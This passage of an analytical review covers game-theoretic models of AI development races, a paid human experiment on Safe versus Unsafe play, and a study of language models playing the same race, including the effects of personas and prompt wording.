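| Share of the rival's earnings lost (γ) | CS overtakes AU at | AS overtakes AU at | All-Safe pays developers more above |
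|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 68% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 74% | 50% |

The last column doesn't change because an all-safe population causes no setbacks and an all-unsafe one has no safe rivals to harm. At γ = 1, CS overtakes AU exactly where all-Safe play starts to give a higher payoff, so copying no longer makes developers too cautious.

Unsafe play spreads more easily when it does more damage to rivals, because imitation depends on relative earnings. The harm lowers a rival's payoff without changing the unsafe developer's own, so Unsafe does better by comparison. Han and colleagues count this spread as a welfare gain because it removes the excess caution in long races.

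The extension also assumes that the chance of a setback is p whether a group has one unsafe developer or five, so it leaves out the danger that extra unsafe rivals could add. Suppose instead that each unsafe developer could independently cause a disaster that ruined them all. In a short race between two developers, Unsafe would then spread at risks from 18% to 71%, even though developers would do better if they all played Safe. In a race between five, the range would be 8% to 88%. Compared with the original assumption, Safe would spread at somewhat lower risks, but it would become the better outcome for developers at far lower ones.

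### Full sharing in the 2026 game

In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, CS does well at high risk partly because it finishes half a step behind an AU rival and so avoids the setback. It loses this advantage if harm is fully shared, so that a single draw, based on the winner's Unsafe rounds, determines whether both developers lose everything.

A CS developer facing an AU rival now earns 16.6 × (1 − p) instead of a certain 16.6. Two AU developers still earn 68 × (1 − p) each, about four times as much, so CS can no longer invade a population of AU developers at any risk below 100%. An AS developer facing an AU rival earns even less, 5.4 × (1 − p). Playing Unsafe against an AU rival doesn't make a disaster more likely, because the rival has already raised the risk to p.

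The payoffs that protect an established CS population don't change, so it still keeps out AU above a risk of about 50% and conditionally unsafe (CAS) above about 65%. The symmetric equilibria among the four strategies become:

| Maximum setback risk | Harm to the winner only | Harm fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| below 61% | AU and CAS | AU and CAS |
| 61% to 65% | AU | AU and CAS |
| 65% to 76% | AU and CS | AU and CS |
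| above 76% | CS | AU and CS |

The largest change is in the bottom row. At a 90% risk, developers who all play Unsafe can expect only 6.8 points each, but with full sharing they have no reason to switch alone, because one who switched to CS would expect 1.7.

Even so, the strategy that imitation favours in the long run hardly changes. By the risk-dominance test, CS has the advantage over both AU and CAS when the risk is above about 65%, compared with 59% and 63% before. The difficulty of leaving an unsafe population changes more. At a 90% risk, about one developer in ten would have to use CS before CS earned more than AU.

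As in the original game, the population can move away from AU more easily by drifting to CAS first. At 90%, a CS newcomer earns about 19 points against a CAS rival, so CS can spread again once about 30% of the population has drifted to CAS.

### When a larger catastrophe makes no difference

Several economists start from a catastrophe that ruins everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even a very large disaster may not stop the race, though many people would expect it to because the winner would lose too.

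In this model, two players each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I. With probability π (pi) the system is safe, and the leader gets its value V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. In the simplest case the follower gets nothing from a safe system, so the expected payoffs are

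leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV > I.

For example, let V be 50, I be 10 and π be 80%. If D is 200, the leader expects −10 and the follower −40. If D is 2,000, the figures are −370 and −400. Leading is better by 30 points in both cases, even though both players would prefer that nobody deployed. The paper calls the values of V where this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, and from 12.5 to 512.5 when D is 2,000.

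A larger catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, its advantage from leading grows from 30 to 40 points when D is 200, and to 130 when D is 2,000.

The cancellation depends on defining "following" as letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. The model doesn't compare deploying or following with both players waiting, although the paper also assumes that more research time makes a system safer. A player that expected its rival to wait too would compare −10 or −370 with zero, so the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. The paper defends its assumption that the rival will deploy on the grounds that the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. It contrasts this with a model from RAND, a policy research organisation,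 in which players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first.

### When a larger catastrophe leads to restraint

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that pausing can be rational if the potential catastrophe is severe enough. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. Only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, and it does so with a probability of 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. How much racing improves a state's chance of winning depends on how uncertain the technology is.

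They measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, against a safe win worth 1. Each state has two thresholds. Above the lower one, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Their formulas give these values for two equally capable states:

| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
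| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, so whether states pause depends on whether they trust each other to do the same. In the first row, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, so a pause can hold only if a catastrophe is considerably worse than a win is good.

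Two states of unequal strength can make different choices. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, because the weaker state has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk of racing.

Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a pause, but that it is growing as governments take the danger more seriously. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes up to 2025. It shows rising concern, but falls short of showing that governments consider the harm from a catastrophe to be several times greater than the benefit of winning.

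Fudenberg and Koh also find that higher risk favours restraint. In their model, firms can stay safe by keeping within a rising safety threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. There is no final prize, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms can't sustain a shared safe pace. When it is intermediate, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria. When it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did.

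In one example from the middle range, two firms that start level at the threshold each get a value of 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms would therefore prefer that they both keep to the safe pace, but neither wants to do so alone.

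### When the number of firms decides

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how the number of firms affects the way they divide resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

The three economists also find a critical number of firms above which the expected harm to a firm from reaching AGI exceeds the benefit, yet the firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning is close to that of the suicide region, but here it applies only in a crowded market. A firm that can credibly commit to caution can make its competitors slow down, which may leave all of them better off.

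The third economist, Mattias Polborn, had earlier reached a different result about the number of rivals. In his model (Polborn 2025), danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. One likely reason for the difference is that each player's chance of winning shrinks as more join, so there is less to gain from staying at a dangerous level. The claim that more rivals mean more risk is common in this literature, but it depends on how the model treats competition.

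### Why the models disagree

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm to others that a racer ignores, and the contest for the prize. All these models include a contest and a shared harm. They differ most in how much a developer can reduce that harm by holding back.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer can't reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back, because its rival immediately deploys the same risky system. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the developer's choice. The same is true in the 2026 game for a developer facing an aggressive (AU) rival when harm is fully shared.

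In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing against a state that races therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe, but only from 15% to about 12.3% in the first row of their table. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, even this small reduction in risk can outweigh the prize.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint achieves more because the rival can see it and respond. Profits grow smoothly with capability, so a firm that breaks away from the safe pace gains little before its rival can start racing too. The threat to respond has the same form as CS, but CS fails in a short race because one step decides the whole prize and a response in the next round comes too late.

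Whether self-interest restrains real developers therefore depends on whether rivals would notice a slowdown and match it, and whether a narrow lead is decisive, both of which these models assume. The number of rivals also matters, because each developer's restraint removes a smaller part of the danger when there are more of them. If the winner takes all and uncertainty is low, extending Roussel and colleagues' contest to five equally capable states raises the first threshold from 1.6 to 3.1 and the second from 8.9 to 14.8. A state that paused while the other four raced would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

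## How do people play the race?

Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play the 2026 game. The players chose Unsafe in a little over half of their decisions, and the maximum setback risk p made little difference. With strong selection, the evolutionary model had predicted almost entirely Unsafe play when p was 10% or 60% and almost entirely Safe play when p was 90%. Players were, however, more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so.

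### How the experiment worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others left before their race began, including 87 who ran out of time and 27 who failed a test of the rules five times. Each person played a single race against one other participant, with p fixed at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players were told to imagine they were companies competing for "technological supremacy", and they chose between buttons labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. This wording could have influenced them in either direction, since "supremacy" makes winning sound important and "unsafe" sounds like something to avoid.

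Everyone received £2 for taking part, plus a bonus of £2 for every 100 points. The prize was therefore worth £2, and a winner who suffered a setback lost little more than that. People may take more risks with £2 than a company would with its future.

Before the race, each player also picked one of six gambles. The safest paid 28 points for certain and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 points with equal probability. Economists use this choice to measure how willing a person is to take risks.

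In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on public record so that they couldn't change them to suit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and expected people's attitudes to risk to influence how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis.

### Higher risk made little difference

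The main analysis covers 338 players and leaves out the first round, when there is no earlier move to react to.

| Maximum setback risk | Players | Unsafe play, people | Unsafe play, model with strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People played Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, and the study was large enough to rule out a big effect. A rough calculation from the reported effect size puts the true difference at no more than about nine percentage points in either direction, while the model predicted a drop of 96 points.

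The difference between 10% and the two higher risks is less certain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing the first results, because their model, revised to include an aggressive opening, predicted clearer differences at lower risk. People did play Unsafe more often at 10% (one figure caption in the paper has the difference the wrong way round). The difference from each of the other conditions is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 for both). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

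But those tests treat the two players in a pair as independent, although they reacted to each other throughout the race. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for this and for the players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, neither difference was significant. They suggest that the history of the race explains later moves better than the risk level does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the differences weren't significant even when the analysis left that history out.

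The three groups differed in timing and nationality as well as risk. The 60% races took place in June and July 2024, the 90% races between August and October, and the 10% races between November 2024 and July 2025. South Africans made up 23% of the players at 60%, 43% at 90% and 69% at 10%. Nationality didn't significantly predict Unsafe play, but people recruited at different times may differ in other, unmeasured ways. This limitation also applies to the preregistered comparison.

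Pham and colleagues reanalysed the public data and found almost no correlation (−0.015) between the gamble people chose and how often they played Unsafe. However, people with different patterns of play had chosen somewhat different gambles, so attitudes to risk may be related to people's patterns of play, even if not to how often they play Unsafe.

### People partly copied their rival

Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression to find out what preceded Unsafe moves. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice when the others stay the same. A coefficient of zero means no effect, and a positive one means that Unsafe becomes more likely. A coefficient of 0.7 means the odds roughly double. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so its results are more tentative.

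The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. After a round in which the player had chosen Safe, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.607 in the full model (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. If the player had also chosen Unsafe, the estimated coefficient is larger, at about 1.0, but the evidence for this increase is weak.

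These effects are much weaker than strict copying would produce. A conditionally safe (CS) or conditionally unsafe (CAS) player would always play Unsafe after a rival's Unsafe move and never after a Safe one. In a simpler version of the regression, the estimated probability of playing Unsafe was about 66% after a rival's Unsafe move and 46% after a Safe one. The same gap of 20 percentage points would appear if one person in five copied strictly and the rest ignored their rival, or if everybody copied a little.

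People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to play Unsafe later, but this effect was about a third as large as that of the rival's last move, and it fell just short of statistical significance in the full model. A player's own previous move had no clear effect.

Even with all these factors, the regression explains little of the variation in people's choices. Pham and colleagues had the same difficulty with a random forest, which combines many decision trees to make a prediction. Given one Safe and one Unsafe decision, it correctly distinguished them 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in its predictions.

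The preregistered analysis gives a different ranking. It is a mixed-effects model, in which each pair of players has its own baseline tendency to play Unsafe:

| Previous move | Main regression | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe | 0.61 (significant) | 0.28 (not quite significant) |
| Player played Unsafe | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.62 (significant) |

(Each figure is the effect when the other player's previous move was Safe.)

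In the preregistered model, the strongest predictor of a player's move is their own last move, and people tended to switch back to Safe after playing Unsafe. The two analyses differ on which factor matters most, although Fernández Domingos and Han present them as consistent.

The difference probably comes from the baselines. Suppose two people provoke each other early on and then both play Unsafe for the rest of the race. The main regression counts this as copying in every round, but the preregistered model attributes much of it to the pair's high baseline. Estimating a baseline from only about nine rounds can also make the effects of previous moves look more negative than they are.

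There is good reason to think people react to their rivals, whichever model is better. The experiment matched strangers at random, so two players in the same condition had no reason to behave alike unless at least one was responding to the other. The data can't establish whether people responded to the last move in particular or to everything that had happened so far. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the causal effect of a single move, because both players' moves depend on the whole history of the race.

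### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, makes a causal claim about a player's position in the race. In the full regression for playing Unsafe, the coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048. If a player who is level had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, a player one step behind would therefore have about a 57% chance.

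This estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If moves were independent, that would be about one round in six. The effects after other rounds follow from adding up the coefficients:

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead, main regression | Same effect, preregistered model |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.08 | +0.11 |
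| Only the player played Unsafe | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.30 |

A negative coefficient means that people who are behind play Unsafe more, which supports the paper's title. But after a player's own Unsafe move, both models estimate that those who are ahead are more likely to play Unsafe again. When the main regression assumes one effect for all situations, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant.

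The one significant result is also fragile. It barely passes the threshold in one of several versions of an exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence. If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient after mutual Safe play shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. In the preregistered model, the p-value is 0.064.

The true effect could still be larger than these estimates. A player can only get ahead by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include many people who like to play Unsafe anyway. This makes being ahead seem to encourage Unsafe play, and could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Pham and colleagues describe the same problem in their races between language models. Including the first move in the regression partly corrects for it and makes the estimate more negative. A better test would randomly start players ahead or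 behind and compare what they do next.

Copying and catching up are also hard to separate in this game. When a rival plays Unsafe and the player doesn't, the player loses half a step to the rival and may then play Unsafe to make it up. This could explain some of the strong effect of the rival's last move. But the effect is strong even after both have played Unsafe, when neither has gained on the other.

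Few people seem to have played mainly to catch up. Pham and colleagues sorted the players into four groups by features of their play, such as their opening move and how they responded to their rival and to their position:

| Group | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Aggressive starters who respond to their rival | 49.9% |
| Cautious starters | 39.0% |
| Players who respond to their rival and catch up | 5.6% |
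| Players who tend to repeat their own moves | 5.6% |

The groups overlap considerably, and Pham and colleagues call the sorting exploratory. Still, it suggests that opening aggressively and then responding in some way to the rival was much more common than choosing a strategy based on position.

The experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Everyone had a rival and could win the same prize, so there was no comparison group of people developing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they varied only the risk of a setback.

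### How well does the evolutionary model fit?

Strong selection fits the human data badly. Its predictions are too high by 35 percentage points at 10% risk and 42 at 60%, and too low by more than 54 percentage points at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han report the best match at a much noisier setting, with a selection strength β of 0.01 and a mutation rate μ of 0.05.

The researchers conclude that the model reproduces the pattern of the experiment, but a very simple alternative also comes close. An even mix of the four strategies produces 50% Unsafe play at every level of risk. This guess ignores the payoffs, yet it misses the human averages by 14 points at 10% risk and by about 6 at the other two risk levels. Guessing 58% at every level would miss by at most 6 points.

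Adding noise was therefore bound to bring the model's predictions closer to the 56% to 64% of the time that people played Unsafe. The model has two adjustable settings and only three averages to match, so a reasonable fit is weak evidence that people choose strategies the way it describes.

A more demanding test is whether the model gets the differences between the conditions right. When selection is weak, the population stays close to an even mix, and the strategies that earn most in that mix become slightly more common. These are the average earnings in an even mix:

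| Risk | Always safe (AS) | Always unsafe (AU) | CS | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.0 | 84.6 | 42.1 | 79.6 |
| 60% | 33.0 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 54.5 |
| 90% | 33.0 | 9.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 |

At 10% risk, the two strategies that open with Unsafe earn far more than the other two, so the model predicts clearly more than 50% Unsafe play. At 60% risk, their advantage is much smaller. With weak selection, the model therefore correctly predicts that Unsafe play drops most between 10% and 60%, while with strong selection it predicts the biggest drop between 60% and 90%.

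At 90% risk, however, AU does much worse than AS, while CS and CAS earn almost the same. The model therefore predicts Unsafe less than 50% of the time, and stronger selection lowers the prediction further, but people played Unsafe 56% of the time. Something the model leaves out must have made them bolder at high risk, such as a wish to win for its own sake, the small stakes or a poor grasp of the odds.

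Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the model with the median player, while the figures above are averages. They did not estimate how many people used each of the four strategies, which would have tested the model more directly. This is hard to estimate because each person played only one short race, and different strategies often produce the same moves in a short race.

### How does this compare with the Prisoner's Dilemma?

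Economists have much more data on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which nobody knows which round will be the last, as in the race. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 studies, covering 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices.

They also describe experiments that identified people's strategies, either by asking for them directly or by estimating them from many games per person. Across 17 versions of the game, these were the shares of the four strategies that correspond to those in the race:

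| Prisoner's Dilemma strategy | Counterpart in the race | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | AS | 0% to 24%, usually under 5% |
| Always defect | AU | 0% to 91% |
| Tit-for-tat | CS | 5% to 55% |
| Tit-for-tat with a selfish opening | CAS | 0% to 14% |

These results support including copying strategies in the race model, and they agree with its prediction that unconditional cooperation is rare. But few people in the Prisoner's Dilemma open selfishly and then copy, while about half of the players in the race were in the group that started aggressively and then responded to the rival. The payoffs may explain this difference. A round of mutual Unsafe play gives both players a higher payoff than a round of mutual Safe play, unlike mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an Unsafe opening is less hostile.

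The main analysis of the race infers strategies from a regression of each move on the moves of the previous round. Dal Bó and Fréchette warn against this method. It misses strategies that depend on older moves, and it doesn't fully account for the possibility that the rival's last move was a response to something the player did earlier.

Grim, a common strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is missing from the race model. A player using Grim cooperates until the rival defects once, then defects for the rest of the game, so the player's choice can depend on a move made many rounds earlier. Grim, always defect and tit-for-tat together account for most players in 15 of the 17 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

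Leaving out Grim matters for the prediction at 60% risk. Against itself and each of the four strategies in the model, a Grim player would make the same moves as a player using the overtaking rule (Safe until behind, then Unsafe until ahead). That rule reversed the strong-selection prediction at 60% risk when mutation was rare. If people bring Grim to the race from other situations, there is little reason to think the original prediction for 60% risk describes them.

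Other findings match more closely. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between attitudes to risk and cooperation, and the choice of gamble likewise did not predict Unsafe play. They also found that a person's very first choice predicts their choices in later games.

Their most relevant finding is about experience. The players in the race had only one attempt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people who play for the first time respond only weakly to the rules of the game, and they respond much more strongly after several games. These are Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round:

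| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |
| Difference | 14 points | 39 points | 61 points |

People have more reason to cooperate when they expect a game to last longer, but beginners barely act on this. People in the race might similarly have learned to tell a 60% risk from a 90% risk if they had played fifteen times. The evolutionary model describes a population that has had a long time to imitate its best earners, so a single attempt is a poor test of its predictions. A single attempt may be a better guide to a decisive race between real companies, because they would also have no chance to practise.

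### Which strategy would have done best against these players?

The best strategy in the race depends on the rival, so it is natural to ask how the four simple strategies would have fared against the people in this experiment. As an approximation, suppose that the rival plays Unsafe at random in each round, as often as people did on average at that level of risk. The expected payoffs are then:

| Risk | AS | AU | CS | CAS |
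|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | **105** | 31 | 78 |
| 60% | 7 | 47 | 27 | **55** |
| 90% | 7 | 12 | 23 | **38** |

At 10% and 60% risk, the strategy with the highest payoff is also the one the strong-selection model predicted would be most common. At 90% risk, the model predicted CS, but CAS has a much higher payoff against these players.

CS is the equilibrium at 90% because it does well against players who start with Safe and keep playing it as long as their rival does. But people played Unsafe nearly half of the time even after a Safe move, so opening with Safe did little to encourage rivals to play Safe. CAS does better against such rivals because it never finishes behind, whereas CS never finishes ahead.

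If the rival also reacts to previous moves as strongly as the regression suggests, the payoffs at 90% change by only about a point. The ranking would be less reliable against more experienced players, who might punish an Unsafe opening more consistently.

Playing Unsafe often at high risk, as people did, therefore looks less irrational than it would if their rivals had been cautious. A player who expected the other to play Unsafe about half the time was right, and had good reason not to always play Safe. But at 60% and 90% risk, even the best of these strategies earns less than the 59 points each player could expect if both always played Safe.

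## How do language models play the race?

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed for people. Some models played almost entirely Safe and others mostly Unsafe. As the maximum setback risk rose, none of them shifted strategy in the way the evolutionary model predicts.

Researchers already use language models to stand in for companies and governments. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), models play the strategy teams of AI companies and divide resources between research, safety and products. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses them in simulated nuclear crises. Researchers can learn about strategy from such simulations only if the models respond sensibly to the situation.

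Models may also come to make or influence these choices for real organisations. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play AI developers, regulators and users, partly because companies might use AI agents to help draft governance guidelines.

Pham and colleagues' main comparison covers seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Most are small, cheap models rather than their makers' strongest. Each model raced against a copy of itself 30 times. Before every move, it received a text prompt with the risk level, the state of the race and the previous moves. A separate program kept score.

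### Can a model keep track of the race?

A model can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" in the right format without having followed the game. Pham and colleagues therefore tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 41 questions about the race, asked in various forms to give 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
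| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, could repeat the rules but usually failed at the steps that a strategy depends on. Pham and colleagues report no such audit for the seven models in their main comparison, which are newer and may well do much better.

In its own races, the Qwen model played Unsafe 52% of the time, close to the human rate. Judged by that rate alone, it looks like a good substitute for a human player.

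Pham and colleagues also gave the model a card with the immediate payoff, progress and risk of each move already worked out. Unsafe play rose to 61%, although the margins of error overlap, and average earnings stayed at about 42 points. Two copies of the model that always played Safe would have averaged about 59 points.

### How often did the models play Unsafe?

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models.

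For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report Unsafe play over whole races at each level of risk:

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
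| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The evolutionary model predicts always unsafe (AU) at 10% risk, conditionally unsafe (CAS) at 60% and conditionally safe (CS) at 90%, so Unsafe play should fall sharply between 60% and 90%, but it doesn't for any of these five models. The two GPT models barely change their play as the risk rises. The Gemini models play Unsafe less often, but still more than half the time at 90%. Pham and colleagues caution that the theory describes strategies spreading through a population, whereas each of these results comes from one model answering prompts.

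Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, but at a lower risk than the theory predicts. It played Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%, and its 33% average implies that it was also almost entirely Safe at 60%. (Pham and colleagues also describe all its races as opening with two Safe moves, which is hard to square with this.)

This switch earns the most for two identical developers who must both always play Safe or both always play Unsafe, because mutual Unsafe play earns more only when the risk is below about 13%. The theory predicts Unsafe play at a 60% risk because a CAS developer can exploit Safe rivals. Opus 5 raced only against itself and never faced a CAS developer, so these races don't show whether it would keep playing Safe against a more aggressive rival.

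### Rival, position or risk?

To find out what each model's choices depended on, Pham and colleagues fitted a random forest to its moves, as they had for the human data. These were the strongest predictors:

| Player | Strongest predictor | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rival's last move | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rival's last move | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rival's last move | 43% |
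| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Rival's last move | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Risk level | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Risk level | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano | Distance ahead or behind | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Distance ahead or behind | 33% |

Some of these figures are misleading. Both instances of Opus 5 played Unsafe at 10% risk and Safe at 90%, so the rival's last move mostly reflects the risk level. This makes Opus 5 seem to copy its rival. The 44% for GPT-5-nano means little because the model played Unsafe so rarely that the forest did no better than guessing at separating its Unsafe moves from its Safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano's moves were also nearly unpredictable.

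Claude Sonnet 5 looks most like a copier and most like people. But two instances of the same model often make the same move whether or not they react to each other, so its figure may also overstate how much it copies.

Racing a model against itself also can't distinguish always safe (AS) from CS, even though at 60% risk CS earns about three times as much as AS against a CAS rival.

### Were people more diverse?

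Pham and colleagues also compared sequences of play over the first five rounds, using 340 people and 60 players for each model. A clustering algorithm that grouped players with similar moves and positions found eleven patterns, and people appeared in all of them. By contrast, 95% of GPT-5-nano's players fell into three mostly Safe patterns, and nearly all of the Claude players fell into two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's players, however, fitted no pattern.

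A second test used a simple decision tree to identify each player as a person or a particular model from their five rounds alone. It correctly identified 97% of the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite players but only 33% of the people, whose play overlapped with that of several models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because there were far more people than players of any one model, which gave people more chances to cover every pattern. The people were also 340 different individuals paired with strangers, whereas 60 players from one model are more like one person playing 60 times against themselves. A better comparison would use a mixed group of models and an equal number of people. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about simulating an industry with copies of a single model, because the copies are likely to vary much less than real decision-makers.

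One similarity Pham and colleagues find between humans and models is that winners played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points among humans and about 20 among models. But the rules guarantee a gap in this direction, since the developer with more Unsafe rounds always wins.

### Personas and wording

In another experiment, the prompt included a persona, a short description of the company's executive. The personas ranged in six steps from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61 for Claude Sonnet 5, 63 for Gemini 3 Flash, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano.

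Raising the setback risk from 10% to 90% changed GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe play by only one point. If a company used such a model to make decisions, the person who wrote the prompt could have far more influence on safety than the level of risk. For Opus 5, by contrast, the risk level changed play at least as much as the persona did.

People's own attitudes to risk had no comparable effect. Their average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had chosen before the race. Pham and colleagues stress that the two measures differ in kind, because the gamble measures something about a person while a persona is an instruction. A large persona effect is therefore evidence that the models follow instructions, not that they have a taste for risk.

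Changing the wording of the game without changing its rules can also affect how a model plays. Pham and colleagues gave the Qwen model eight different stories for the same game. With a story about technology, it never played Unsafe at any level of risk, but with others it did so up to about a third of the time. They also replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model had failed a comprehension test for this version, and the effect of the letters was not fully separated from other differences between runs, so this result is evidence of unstable output, not of strategy.

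Larger models are also sensitive to how a game is presented. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models one-off dilemmas in realistic settings, including arms races structured as Prisoner's Dilemmas. On average, two copies of a model cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, but this ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt contained only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time. The labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" may therefore account for some of the caution in the race.

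### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues ran larger races with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, again using copies of one model in each race. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84% and 87% of the time.

In theory, safe play becomes harder to sustain with more rivals, but neither model's Unsafe play rose steadily from three players to five. This is a weak test of the theory because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the round payoffs and the length of the prompt.

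The effect of a player's rank depended on the persona. These are the rates of Unsafe play for GPT-5-nano:

| Persona | In the lead or tied for it | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Intermediate | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 50.2% |

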